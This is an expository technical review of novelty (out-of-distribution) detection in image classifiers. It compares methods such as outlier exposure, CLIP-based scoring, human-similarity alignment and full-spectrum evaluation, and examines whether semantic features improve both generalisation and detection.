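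Colour was relevant to the task in that experiment but irrelevant in another, where cones of any colour were normal and cubes were novel. The training pictures at first showed only red cones, and Deecke and colleagues then added other colours one at a time. Their method was better than SAD and DSVDD at telling cubes from cones in every colour, especially when training had included few colours. The 2019 hypothesis predicts this behaviour for more semantic features, although pictures of a robot arm holding a cone are much simpler than ordinary photographs.

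They also repeated Ahmed and Courville's hold-out-class tests, on which ODIN with rotation prediction had the best earlier average precision. The table shows how average precision rose as they added each part of their method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN with rotation prediction | 41.6% | 25.1% |
| Outlier exposure, random starting weights | 60.3% | 32.9% |
| Outlier exposure, pretrained weights | 64.9% | 38.6% |
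| ADIB (the same with the penalty) | 74.6% | 49.5% |

On CIFAR-10, more than half of the 33-point improvement came before any pretraining. Outlier exposure gives a large advantage because it uses examples of other categories, which Ahmed and Courville assumed were unavailable. CIFAR-100 is also an unusually suitable source of these examples. In a different CIFAR-10 test, with one normal category and nine novel ones, using house numbers instead of CIFAR-100 as the outliers lowered ADIB's AUROC from 99.1% to 79.8%.

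Pretrained weights and the penalty added another 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on STL-10. This supports the idea that features from a broader task help detect novel categories, but ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, so dogs were not new to the network when they were withheld. The experiments also don't measure generalisation in classification, since these detectors treat all nine known categories as one normal group.

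### Comparing a picture with category names

CLIP learns from captioned pictures instead of a fixed list of categories. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained together to produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption. Captions mention materials, parts and activities as well as categories, so matching them may require a fuller description of the picture than naming its category does.

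CLIP can classify pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. For each known category c, the text encoder processes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", and the logit is the scaled similarity between the phrase and the picture:

z_c = 100 × cos(image vector, text vector for c)

Suppose the cosines for three category names are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. The highest probability is then 99.99%. For a novel object with cosines of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.20, it is only 78.7%, so MSP can detect that the object is novel. But cosines of 0.12, 0.02 and 0.02 would again give 99.99%, although none of the names fits the picture well.

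*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary ResNet-18, zero-shot CLIP, and a linear probe trained on CLIP's image features. The COOkeD method averages the class probabilities of all three. The table gives the AUROC of MSP for detecting novel categories that resemble the known ones. In the second row, the known pictures also include altered ImageNet images, such as corrupted photographs and renditions.

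| Known pictures | Novel pictures | ResNet-18 | Probe on CLIP | Zero-shot CLIP | COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO | 77.66% | 76.92% | 75.06% | 82.22% |
| ImageNet with covariate shift | NINCO | 63.91% | 60.40% | 66.17% | 68.12% |
| Textures | Withheld textures | 71.53% | 80.74% | 59.63% | 77.70% |
| Satellite images | Withheld land types | 94.91% | 96.32% | 72.50% | 94.30% |

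Zero-shot CLIP was worst on clean ImageNet pictures but best of the single classifiers under covariate shift. It did poorly on textures and satellite images, which differ from most of its training pictures, and its accuracy on them was also low (55.76% on textures, against 83.70% for the probe). Pretraining on captions therefore does not give features, or names, that suit every task.

The probe and zero-shot CLIP use the same image features, so differences in their results come from the final layer. Under covariate shift, the probe was more accurate (61.94% against 59.22%) but 5.8 points worse at detecting novel categories. Training the final layer on ordinary ImageNet photographs apparently made the classifier less confident about known objects whose appearance had changed.

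Adding CLIP can improve generalisation without improving the detection of novel categories. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested COOkeD, which combines a ResNet-50 with a larger CLIP model, against SCALE, a novelty score that uses the ResNet-50 alone. When the pictures of known categories included altered ones, COOkeD's accuracy was 74.33%, compared with 54.35% for the ResNet-50. Its average AUROC was 75.44%, slightly below SCALE's 76.76%.

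### Using words for everything else

Comparing the picture with unrelated words as well can correct misleadingly high probabilities. If the object with cosines of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.20 has a cosine of 0.28 with the word "tent", adding that word lowers the total probability of the three known categories to 0.3%. So text can describe novel categories without any pictures of them.

ClusterMine, which Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ClusterMine*, does this without being given the names of the known categories. It works in four steps:

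1. An algorithm sorts the unlabelled known pictures into about 4,000 clusters, using CLIP's image features.
2. CLIP matches each picture with the closest of about 79,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet.
3. The most common word in each cluster becomes a known concept. Several clusters can share a word.
4. All remaining words become negative concepts.

ClusterMine scores a test picture by the share of softmax probability on the known concepts, and a low share indicates novelty. With a large CLIP model, it reached an AUROC of 92.87% on NINCO and 91.53% on ImageNet-OOD, compared with 88.78% and 89.65% for MSP with the true category names. The best AUROC on ImageNet-OOD with the convolutional networks that Yang and colleagues tested was only 80.7%, so most of the improvement came from the network rather than the mined words.

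Adaloglou and colleagues then changed the appearance of the known pictures but kept the same six sets of novel ones. They compared ClusterMine with NegLabel, which uses the true category names and selects the words least similar to those names as negative concepts. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Known pictures | NegLabel | ClusterMine |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet photographs | 92.27% | 94.56% |
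| Newly collected photographs | 90.49% | 92.70% |
| Sketches | 93.06% | 92.47% |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 91.70% | 90.78% |
| Noise, blur and weather effects | 86.33% | 88.94% |
| Photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong | 84.43% | 86.76% |

The result for renditions differs greatly from those of Yang and colleagues' convolutional networks, which all scored below 50% on renditions against ImageNet-OOD. The novel pictures were different, but that probably does not explain such a large gap. CLIP's features seem to follow category much more closely than appearance. However, the captioned internet pictures used to train CLIP probably include many drawings and sculptures, so it may already have been familiar with these styles.

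### The error that remains in very large networks

Larger networks and more varied pictures might eventually produce features rich enough to overcome the misspecification argument. To test this, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared twelve networks that differed in size and pretraining. The largest was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, pretrained on an internet-scale collection of pictures. Even with this network, the linear oracle trained on both known and novel pictures had an error (1 minus AUROC) of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

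Li and colleagues found that the oracle's error shrank very slowly as networks grew. The best practical score remained well below the oracle's, and choosing the most useful feature directions for the Mahalanobis distance closed much of that gap. Scaling therefore improves the features but doesn't identify which ones the detector should use. Some of the oracle's error could come from ambiguous pictures. Even its total error is small compared with the errors of most practical detectors on this dataset, which suggests that finding the right features is now a larger problem than learning them.

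### Reshaping features to match human judgements

Human similarity judgements are one way to decide which directions matter without examples of the novel categories. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. They froze the pretrained network and learned a matrix W and a vector b that change its features from f(x) to Wf(x) + b.

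For three pictures i, j and k, let S be the similarity between the transformed features of each pair. The model gives the pair i and j this probability of being the most similar:

p(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

Suppose the similarities are 0.5 for a tabby and a hairless cat, 1.5 for the tabby and a furry cushion, and 0.2 for the hairless cat and the cushion. If people choose the cushion as the odd one out, the model gives their answer a probability of only 22%. Training then changes W to bring the two cats closer or move the cushion away.

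Because the pictures in each triplet were chosen at random, people's answers mostly reflect broad groups such as animals and tools. Fitting W to these answers alone can destroy finer distinctions. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore developed the gLocal transform, which uses a combined loss:

loss = (1 − α) × human loss + α × local loss + λ‖W − wI‖²

The human loss is the average of −log p for the pairs that people judged most similar. The local loss penalises changes to which ImageNet pictures are close together. The last term keeps W close to wI, where I is the identity matrix and w is the average of W's diagonal entries. After the gLocal transform, 76.3% of pictures kept their original nearest neighbour, compared with 12.2% after fitting to human answers with only an ordinary penalty on large weights.

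The table gives results for the same CLIP architecture pretrained on two collections of captioned pictures, WIT and LAION-2B. Few-shot accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier trained on five labelled pictures per category. For anomaly detection, one category is normal and all others are novel, and the score is based on the distance to the five nearest normal pictures.

| Pretraining data and measure | Original features | Human loss only | gLocal |
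|---|---|---|---|
| WIT: agreement with people | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| WIT: few-shot accuracy | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| WIT: anomaly detection (AUROC) | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |
| LAION-2B: agreement with people | 47.50% | 60.47% | 60.38% |
| LAION-2B: few-shot accuracy | 71.10% | 50.71% | 72.27% |
| LAION-2B: anomaly detection (AUROC) | 94.79% | 93.09% | 96.65% |

The two transforms agreed with human judgements almost equally well, but one lowered few-shot accuracy by about 20 points and the other raised it. With WIT, the human loss alone improved detection but made generalisation much worse. Agreement with human judgements therefore does not guarantee better generalisation or better detection, and one can improve without the other.

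The gLocal results are still among the better evidence for the hypothesis, because the network and its pretraining are the same before and after the transform. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried training on false answers, in which the odd one out differed from the human choice. This either left the features unchanged or substantially worsened performance, so the content of the judgements evidently mattered. But the transform did not improve anomaly detection for networks trained only on ImageNet. The researchers suspect that those networks had not learned the concepts people use, which a linear transform can emphasise but not create.

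The conclusion also depends on the kind of novelty tested. Some of the largest gains came when the normal category was a broad group and the test included new members of it. For example, training might include three kinds of fish and the test two others, which the detector should accept as normal. In the CIFAR-100 version of this test, the gLocal transform raised AUROC from 73.69% to 87.11% for the network pretrained on WIT. A naturalist looking for unrecorded species needs a detector that flags new members instead, and moving related animals closer together might make a new species harder to detect.

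### Alignment at several levels of detail

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, extended the idea from a linear transform to retraining the network itself. Collecting human answers for millions of triplets would be too expensive, so they first fitted a large "teacher" network to existing answers. The teacher matched 61.7% of held-out human choices, close to the estimated maximum of 66.67% set by disagreement between people. It then supplied similarity judgements for ImageNet pictures. AligNet models are networks trained to reproduce these judgements, including the teacher's uncertainty.

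An ordinary vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, which closely matches the concern behind the 2019 hypothesis. After AligNet training, lizards were closer to other animals. To measure such changes, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a new set of human odd-one-out judgements. On triplets from broadly different categories, the networks' agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. Agreement within a single category also improved for most networks, though less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model that processes pictures and text, performed about as well as the better vision networks did before AligNet training.

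The networks had learned from judgements of the same kind, so results on other tasks are more informative. Accuracy with one labelled example per category improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy also improved for every network on BREEDS, where the test pictures show different subcategories from the training pictures, and on ImageNet-A, photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, where the gains reached 9.5 points. These results support the claim about generalisation. A hold-out-class test of the same networks before and after AligNet training would show whether detection of novel categories also improves.

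### When the novel categories are not new to the network

A category that is missing from the classifier's list may still have been in the pretraining data. Vaze and colleagues noticed this with a vision transformer that did not follow their general trend between accuracy and detection. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes categories from the test's "unseen" splits. Most of the other networks in the comparison had learned only from the 1,000 known categories.

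This exposure could improve detection without making the features more semantic in general. If pretraining included labelled pictures of tents, the network may have features for tents, which would make a tent easy to distinguish from cars and trucks. That helps a user whose novel objects are common things missing from the classifier's short list of classes, but not a user looking for a species that nobody has photographed. The 2019 hypothesis covers both cases.

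Captions make exposure to novel categories harder to trace, and ClusterMine adds another form of exposure. The categories in ImageNet-OOD come from WordNet, so most of their names should be among ClusterMine's negative concepts. Adaloglou and colleagues tried a different list of about 270,000 words, which lowered average AUROC from 94.56% to 92.90%. Adding the missing names of known categories raised it to 94.10%, so most of the loss came from their absence. But the new list may also have contained many of the novel categories' names, so the experiment does not rule out that these names helped.

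The most direct control is to remove the novel categories from the pretraining data and retrain the network. For captioned data, this means removing pictures whose captions use a category's name or a synonym, then searching by appearance for examples whose captions don't name it. A second network should be trained with the same number of pictures removed from unrelated categories, because a smaller dataset could itself weaken the features. If AUROC were 90% with all the data, 89% without the unrelated pictures and 84% without the novel categories, exposure to the novel categories would account for about five points. If a network of the same design trained only on the known categories reached 78%, the six points between 78% and 84% would be a benefit of broader pretraining that did not depend on having seen the novel objects.

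Retraining a very large network is expensive, but researchers can run other checks without it. They can count how often each novel category appears in the captions and test whether the common ones are easier to detect, comparing only categories that are equally similar to the known ones. They can also test on species or products first photographed after the pretraining data were collected. Researchers need to decide separately how to treat close relatives of a novel category. A network trained without images of a particular spider species may have been trained on hundreds of others, so removing all spiders from its pretraining data would test a much stronger kind of novelty than removing one species.

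## Measuring generalisation alongside detection

The 2019 hypothesis predicts that one change in a classifier's features will improve both generalisation and the detection of novel categories, so a test has to measure both on the same classifiers. Many studies measure only one. Those that measure both don't always define generalisation the same way, and a method can improve one kind of generalisation while damaging another.

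### Three meanings of generalisation

The simplest kind of generalisation is accuracy on new pictures from the same source as the training pictures. For a classifier of cars and trucks, these might be photographs from the same cameras on the same streets. Ahmed and Courville measured only this kind. A more demanding kind is accuracy under covariate shift, when the cars and trucks appear in fog, at night or in sketches. The third kind, transfer, concerns the classifier's features rather than its answers. Researchers usually measure it by training a linear probe on those features for a different task, such as telling bicycles from sledges.

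A classifier that relies on the background can do well on new pictures from the same source and still fail under covariate shift. Transfer may depend on properties that the original labels never required, such as the wheels that distinguish bicycles from sledges.

Ordinary accuracy can sometimes predict accuracy under covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* cites 2021 work by Miller and colleagues that found a strong linear relationship between the two. But the relationship fails when a shortcut works on the ordinary test. In the coloured-digit experiment by Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, group-invariant training slightly lowered ordinary accuracy but more than doubled accuracy on digits with swapped colours.

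Results also depend on what the researchers knew about the new pictures. In their survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) distinguish domain generalisation, which uses no pictures from the new setting, from domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled ones, and transfer learning, which uses labelled ones. They argue that one model should cope with both covariate and semantic shift, and express this as minimising the sum of two risks, one for each shift. The two risks also need to be reported separately, because a sum can hide a trade-off between them. For example, risks of 0.1 and 0.3 have the same sum as risks of 0.3 and 0.1.

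### Full-spectrum evaluation

Researchers have disagreed about whether a detector should accept a familiar object with an unfamiliar appearance. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, point to a 2020 evaluation of Generalized ODIN in which every covariate-shifted image was supposed to be flagged. A classifier that treated a blurred dog exactly like a sharp one would have done badly on that test.

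In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) objected that this contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. They introduced full-spectrum evaluation, which uses four groups of pictures: known categories as they appeared in training, known categories with a changed appearance, novel categories close to the known ones, and novel categories far from them. The classifier should name the objects in the first two groups, and the detector should flag only the last two.

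A full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average. If a share s of the known pictures have a changed appearance, then

full-spectrum AUROC = (1 − s) × A₀ + s × A₁

where A₀ is the AUROC for telling novel pictures from ordinary known ones, and A₁ is the AUROC for telling them from altered known ones. Whenever the full-spectrum figure is below A₀, A₁ must be lower still.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports full-spectrum results for ImageNet and for ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 categories. The paper's method, RAS, ranks the numbers in a picture's feature vector and replaces each with the average training value at the same rank. If the averages were 4, 2 and 1, the features (5, 0.5, 3) would become (4, 1, 2). RAS then computes the energy score from the new features. ASH-S, another method in the comparison, sets the smaller features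 to zero and scales up the rest.

The table gives the average AUROC over five sets of novel pictures. The standard figures come from a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-200 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and the full-spectrum figures presumably do too.

| Score | ImageNet-200, standard | ImageNet-200, full-spectrum | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.41% | 61.41% | 81.55% | 67.71% |
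| Energy | 87.51% | 58.96% | 84.03% | 66.67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.60% | 61.85% | 66.72% | 58.62% |
| KNN | 88.52% | 62.82% | 82.55% | 66.34% |
| RAS | 89.51% | 63.61% | 86.55% | 70.25% |
| ASH-S | 90.51% | 67.18% | 89.68% | 76.25% |

Every score did worse on the full-spectrum test. On ImageNet-200, MSP's AUROC for altered known pictures alone must be below 61.41%. The energy score did better than MSP on both standard tests but worse on both full-spectrum tests, so its advantage does not hold when the appearance of the known pictures changes. The drop from one test to the other depends on s as well as on the detector, so comparing the drops for the two datasets is unreliable.

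The results vary widely between the sets of novel pictures, which the averages don't show. On full-spectrum ImageNet, ASH-S beat MSP by 20.2 points on textures but by only 1.5 on NINCO, and it did 2 points worse on the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Its lead is therefore smallest where the novel pictures most resemble the known ones. Its lead also depends on the network. On the standard ImageNet test with a vision transformer, whose features can be negative, ASH-S scored only 22.68%, far below chance. The Mahalanobis distance slightly beat MSP on average on full-spectrum ImageNet-200, but only because of textures. It did worse on the other four sets.

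A full-spectrum test is meant to measure generalisation as well as detection, but AUROC does not show whether the classifier labelled the altered objects correctly. Reporting accuracy alongside AUROC helps, but the two figures do not show whether the detector flags the pictures that the classifier mislabels. Suppose two classifiers each label 600 of 1,000 altered pictures correctly, and their detectors each flag 400. If the first detector flags exactly the 400 mislabelled pictures, its user receives 600 correct labels and no wrong ones. If the second flags 400 correctly labelled pictures, its user receives 200 correct labels and 400 wrong ones. A combined measure would count the known pictures that the system accepts and labels correctly, at a threshold that catches a fixed share of the novel ones.

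Changing the detection score has little effect on generalisation. Guglielmo and Masana found that RAS lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.17% to 76.04%, and that RAS and similar adjustments left accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images about the same on average. This is unsurprising, because these methods don't retrain the network. A test of the 2019 hypothesis should hold the score fixed and compare classifiers trained in different ways.

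### Altering the novel pictures too

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticises full-spectrum tests for ignoring differences in appearance between the known and novel pictures. If the known pictures include sketches and the novel ones are all photographs, a detector that reacts to sketches loses points even if it also recognises novelty. In the paper's benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, the known and novel pictures have matching changes in appearance.

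An imaginary detector shows what the matched comparison adds. Suppose that it gives these novelty scores:

| | Photograph | Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Known object | 1 | 4 |
| Novel object | 3 | 6 |

The detector separates known from novel objects perfectly within photographs or within sketches. But it gives a known object in a sketch a higher novelty score (4) than a novel object in a photograph (3), so no single threshold works for both kinds of image. Together, the matched and mixed comparisons show that the features still contain category information after the change in appearance, but that the score also responds to appearance. Real detectors tend to respond to both category and appearance, as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) confirmed by varying the two shifts gradually.

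The difference matters for the 2019 hypothesis because the two failures have different remedies. A classifier that fails the matched comparison needs better features, while one that passes it but fails the mixed comparison may need only a score that accounts for appearance.

### The cost of training for uncertainty

Outlier exposure, the technique behind much of Deecke and colleagues' improvement in the hold-out-class tests, shows how a method can gain on detection at the expense of generalisation. When the network also has to classify, outlier exposure adds a second term to the loss:

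loss = −log p_y(x) + α × ( −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′) )

Here x is a picture from a known category, y is its label, x′ is an outlier, and K is the number of known categories. The second term is smallest when the network gives every category the same probability. With ten categories, the term is 2.30 when the probabilities are equal and 4.15 when the network gives 91% to "cat" and 1% to each of the others.

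Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with and without this term, setting α to 0.5 and using TIN-597 as the outlier set. They averaged the results over three training runs. The term improved detection on most of the six sets of novel images, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers, textures and scenes. It did not improve detection on handwritten digits, probably because these look so unlike the natural photographs in the usual benchmarks.

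Li and colleagues measured generalisation on the nine categories that STL-10 shares with CIFAR-10, on another ten-category dataset, CINIC-10, and on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these tests. They attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain over a large range of inputs. A cat photographed in an unusual way may resemble the outliers, on which the network was trained to be uncertain, more than it resembles the training cats.

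Lower confidence alone would not reduce accuracy, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the highest one highest. The wrong label must have had the highest logit more often, which happens more easily when the logits are nearly equal. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures also fell significantly, so part of the loss under covariate shift may reflect a weaker classifier overall. The experiment used one kind of network, one outlier set and one value of α. Repeating it with several values of α would show whether a smaller one can keep most of the gain in detection while reducing accuracy less.

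### Neural collapse

Another trade-off arises without any outliers. When a network trains on labels for a long time, the features of all the pictures in a category tend to contract towards their average, and the averages of different categories spread out until they are about equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse. They measure the contraction with NC1, which compares the spread of features within categories with the spread between them. A lower NC1 means more collapse.

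Collapse can make novel objects easier to detect. Suppose one feature has an average of 0 for a known category and 1 for a novel one, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Using that feature as the novelty score gives an AUROC of 76%. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.25 but the averages stay the same, the AUROC rises to 99.8%. If training also lowers the novel category's average to 0.25, the AUROC falls back to 76%. Collapse therefore helps only when it contracts the known categories more than it moves the novel ones towards them.

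The same contraction should harm transfer. If every dog has nearly the same features, a new final layer has little information to distinguish a beagle from a poodle.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of networks trained on 100 ImageNet categories. The encoder is the main part of the network, and the projector follows it. The table gives results for a version whose final layer has fixed weights set at equal angles. Transfer and detection errors are averages over eight other datasets.

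| Features | NC1 | Error on known categories | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 3.794 | 16.40% | 57.42% | 90.59% |
| Projector | 0.088 | 13.56% | 84.37% | 69.49% |

The more collapsed features were better for detection and much worse for transfer. On NINCO, using features from the projector instead of the encoder lowered the detection error from 87.25% to 68.20% but raised the transfer error from 36.31% to 96.94%.

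The projector's advantage over the encoder in detection was uneven. It was by far the largest on CIFAR-100, where the error fell from 98.98% to 26.45%. CIFAR-100 images are tiny and become blurred when enlarged for an ImageNet network, so the projector may have responded partly to their appearance. Without CIFAR-100, the average advantage shrinks from 21 percentage points to 14. There was almost no difference for aircraft, and the projector did worse than the encoder for pets (96.05% error against 86.48%). The eight datasets also include ImageNet-R, whose renditions may show some of the 100 known categories. Flagging those as novel would count as an error in a full-spectrum test.

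Transfer depends on more than collapse. The encoder in the paper's recommended version was more collapsed than the one in the table, with an NC1 of 2.175, yet its transfer error was lower, at 41.85%. An encoder and a projector also differ in their position in the network, as well as in their degree of collapse. Still, the table suggests a practical way round the trade-off, which is to use the encoder's features for new tasks and the projector's for detection.

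### Methods that aim at both goals

In the paper that introduced full-spectrum evaluation, Yang and colleagues also proposed SEM, a score meant to respond to novel categories but not to changes in appearance. SEM divides a probability based on high-level features, which contain both semantic and non-semantic information, by one based on low-level statistics that describe only the style of the picture. If category and style are independent, the first probability is p(category) × p(style), so dividing by p(style) leaves p(category).

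For example, suppose that cats have a probability of 0.1, photographs 0.9 and paintings 0.01. A photographed cat has a joint probability of 0.09 and a painted cat 0.001, but dividing by the probability of the style gives 0.1 for both. The main weakness of this method is that it assumes style and category are independent. If waterbirds nearly always appear on water, this assumption fails, and the division no longer separates category from style. Low-level statistics may also capture semantic features such as coat patterns, which SEM would then cancel. SEM needs no novel pictures, but because it is a score, it does not change the classifier's accuracy.

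*Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) creates its outliers with an image generator instead of taking them from an existing dataset. It reports consistently strong detection results in a full-spectrum test on ImageNet-200, where the altered pictures of known categories include corrupted photographs, renditions and newly collected photographs. These results do not establish that the classifier names the objects in altered pictures more accurately. Image generators also usually learn from very large picture collections, which may include the supposedly novel categories.

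A third option is to learn from the unlabelled pictures that a system receives in use, which mix known and novel objects. This is a case of positive-unlabelled learning, in which a classifier has labelled examples of one group and an unlabelled mixture of two. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, explain the principle and mention that other researchers have applied it to out-of-distribution detection. If a share π of the mixture is known, then

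p_mixture = π × p_known + (1 − π) × p_novel

and rearranging gives

p_novel = (p_mixture − π × p_known) / (1 − π)

Suppose that 80% of the incoming pictures show cars and trucks, all with visible wheels, and that 85% of all incoming pictures show wheels. Then (0.85 − 0.8) / 0.2, or 25%, of the novel objects have wheels. The absence of wheels is now a sign that an object is novel, which the network could not have learned from the labels for cars and trucks.

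The calculation assumes that known objects look the same in use as they did in training. Suppose nothing novel arrives, but darkness hides the wheels of 15% of the vehicles. Wheels are again visible in 85% of the pictures in the mixture, and the method would wrongly infer that some objects are novel. To serve both generalisation and detection, it has to separate ordinary known objects, known objects whose appearance has changed, and novel objects. This requires some labelled examples from the new setting or an assumption about how the two shifts differ. The mixture also contains examples of the novel categories, so success with it would not show that semantic features learned from known categories are enough to detect novel ones.

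### Which conflicts would count against the hypothesis

The training target itself may have caused the drop in accuracy from outlier exposure, so the drop is not evidence against the hypothesis. The second loss term rewards uncertainty, whatever the features represent. One could check this by freezing the network's features and training a new final layer on the known categories without the outlier term. If accuracy under covariate shift recovered, the features would have been adequate and the target would have caused the drop. If it did not, training would have removed information from the features as well. Even that result would count against the hypothesis only if a separate measurement showed that outlier exposure had made the features more semantic.

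Whether neural collapse puts detection and generalisation in conflict depends on what generalisation means. The projector had a lower error than the encoder on both the known categories and detection, so detection improved together with ordinary accuracy, which is what generalisation meant in Ahmed and Courville's experiments. Detection and transfer, however, moved in opposite directions. The results do not show which layer's features are more semantic, because collapse discards differences within a category, and these include both nuisance features, such as the background, and details that would be semantic for another task, such as a dog's breed.

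Ignoring covariate shift also unavoidably conflicts with detecting it. Gabetni and colleagues argue that detecting covariate shift is useful in its own right, for example in healthcare and finance, and warn that methods for generalising across domains may deliberately remove the information needed to do so. Their detector uses an intermediate layer of a vision transformer. The hypothesis does not imply that covariate shift will be detected, but a system could detect it from an earlier layer while the final features ignore appearance.

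The hypothesis would lose support if an intervention made the features measurably more semantic, without directly rewarding uncertainty, and improved either detection or accuracy under covariate shift at the expense of the other. Dog breeds are a plausible test case. Coat markings can separate a new breed from the known ones, but they disappear in a sketch or a blurred photograph. Markings and body shape are both semantic, but a classifier that relies on markings might detect the new breed and fail on sketches, while one that relies on body shape might do the reverse. Sawada and colleagues' shape-oriented network was more accurate than the standard one on sketches and less accurate on dog breeds. Withholding one breed at a time from both networks would show whether detection follows the same pattern.

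## Separating the effect of semantic features from the effect of accuracy

The main alternative to the 2019 hypothesis is that any change that improves a network's classification accuracy also improves its detection of novel categories, whatever its features represent. If so, an auxiliary task helps only by raising accuracy, and longer training or a larger network would work just as well. The two explanations are hard to separate because making features more semantic may itself raise accuracy.

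### How closely detection follows accuracy

Vaze and colleagues found that better classifiers also tended to be better at detecting novel categories, although one might expect their features to fit the known categories too closely. They trained a small convolutional network in three ways on the usual small benchmarks, which split the categories of datasets such as CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet into known and novel ones. The correlation between accuracy on the known categories and AUROC for the novel ones was 0.95.

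Differences between the datasets probably explain much of that correlation. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unfamiliar digits are easy to detect, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. Pooling the datasets would therefore give a high correlation even if improving a classifier's accuracy on any one of them did not improve detection.

The ImageNet comparison avoids this problem because all the networks have the same known and novel categories. Across networks of very different designs, the correlation was 0.88 for the Hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and 0.63 for the Easy split. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00.

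Vaze and colleagues also improved the training by using more epochs, more varied alterations of the images and slightly softened labels. On TinyImageNet, this raised the AUROC of MSP from a previously published 57.7% to 82.7%. Using the maximum logit instead of MSP added only 0.3 points. The same improvements raised the AUROC of ARPL + CS, a specialised detection method, from 78.2% to 82.5%. Across all the benchmarks, ARPL + CS and the maximum logit then performed almost equally well. Much of the apparent advantage of specialised methods may therefore have come from more careful training.

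These results fit the accuracy explanation but do not rule out the semantic one. A deeper ResNet may be more accurate because its features capture more of an object's parts, and nobody measured the features of these networks.

### Why accuracy might improve detection

Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the correlation. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. With unlimited data, the classifier that minimises the usual training loss is perfectly calibrated. A classifier with a lower test error should be closer to this ideal, so its low confidence should be a better sign of novelty.

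The last step does not follow, because calibration concerns pictures whose correct label is on the list. Every label is wrong for a novel object, so a confidence that matched the classifier's accuracy would be zero, but a classifier with ten categories always gives one of them at least 10%. A classifier of cars and trucks can be perfectly calibrated on both and still be 99% confident that a shipping container is a truck. Calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking either. A classifier that gives every picture the same probabilities, equal to the frequencies of the categories, is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for detecting novelty is 50%.

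Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the link between calibration and detection. They applied 21 novelty scores to eight sets of novel pictures, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods. Calibration error had a rank correlation of only −0.17 with AUROC. Most of that correlation came from adversarially trained networks, whose training pictures contain small changes chosen to cause mistakes, and there was little or none among the other networks.

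Accuracy can improve detection in a simpler way. Known pictures that the classifier gets wrong tend to have low confidence, so they look novel, and a more accurate classifier produces fewer of them. In Krumpl and colleagues' results, MSP separated novel pictures from correctly labelled known ones with an average AUROC of 90.72%, but from wrongly labelled ones with only 67.70%. If both figures stay fixed, raising accuracy by four percentage points increases the overall AUROC by

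0.04 × (90.72 − 67.70) = 0.92 points

without any change in how novel objects look to the network. For GRAM, a score based on statistics from several layers, the two AUROCs were almost identical (89.67% and 89.66%), so extra accuracy would give it nothing in this way.

This effect could be larger for average precision, because wrongly labelled known pictures are often among the first false alarms. In the CIFAR-10 hold-out-class experiments, each classifier was tested on 9,000 known pictures and 1,000 novel ones. Rotation prediction reduced the number of wrongly labelled known pictures from about 357 to 285. Recalculating average precision using only the known pictures that both classifiers label correctly would show how much of the improvement remains.

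### Raising accuracy without improving detection

Ahmed and Courville anticipated the accuracy explanation and addressed it with the masking experiment described earlier. Hiding part of each training picture raised accuracy by 0.24 points but lowered average precision by 0.51. The fall in precision may be due to chance, but the experiment is still some evidence against that explanation.

Rotation prediction raised average precision by 5.30 points and accuracy by 0.80, or 6.6 points of average precision per point of accuracy. At that rate, masking should have raised average precision by 1.6 points, but the observed change was 2.1 points lower. This difference is about four standard errors, although the standard error is itself uncertain because it comes from so few runs.

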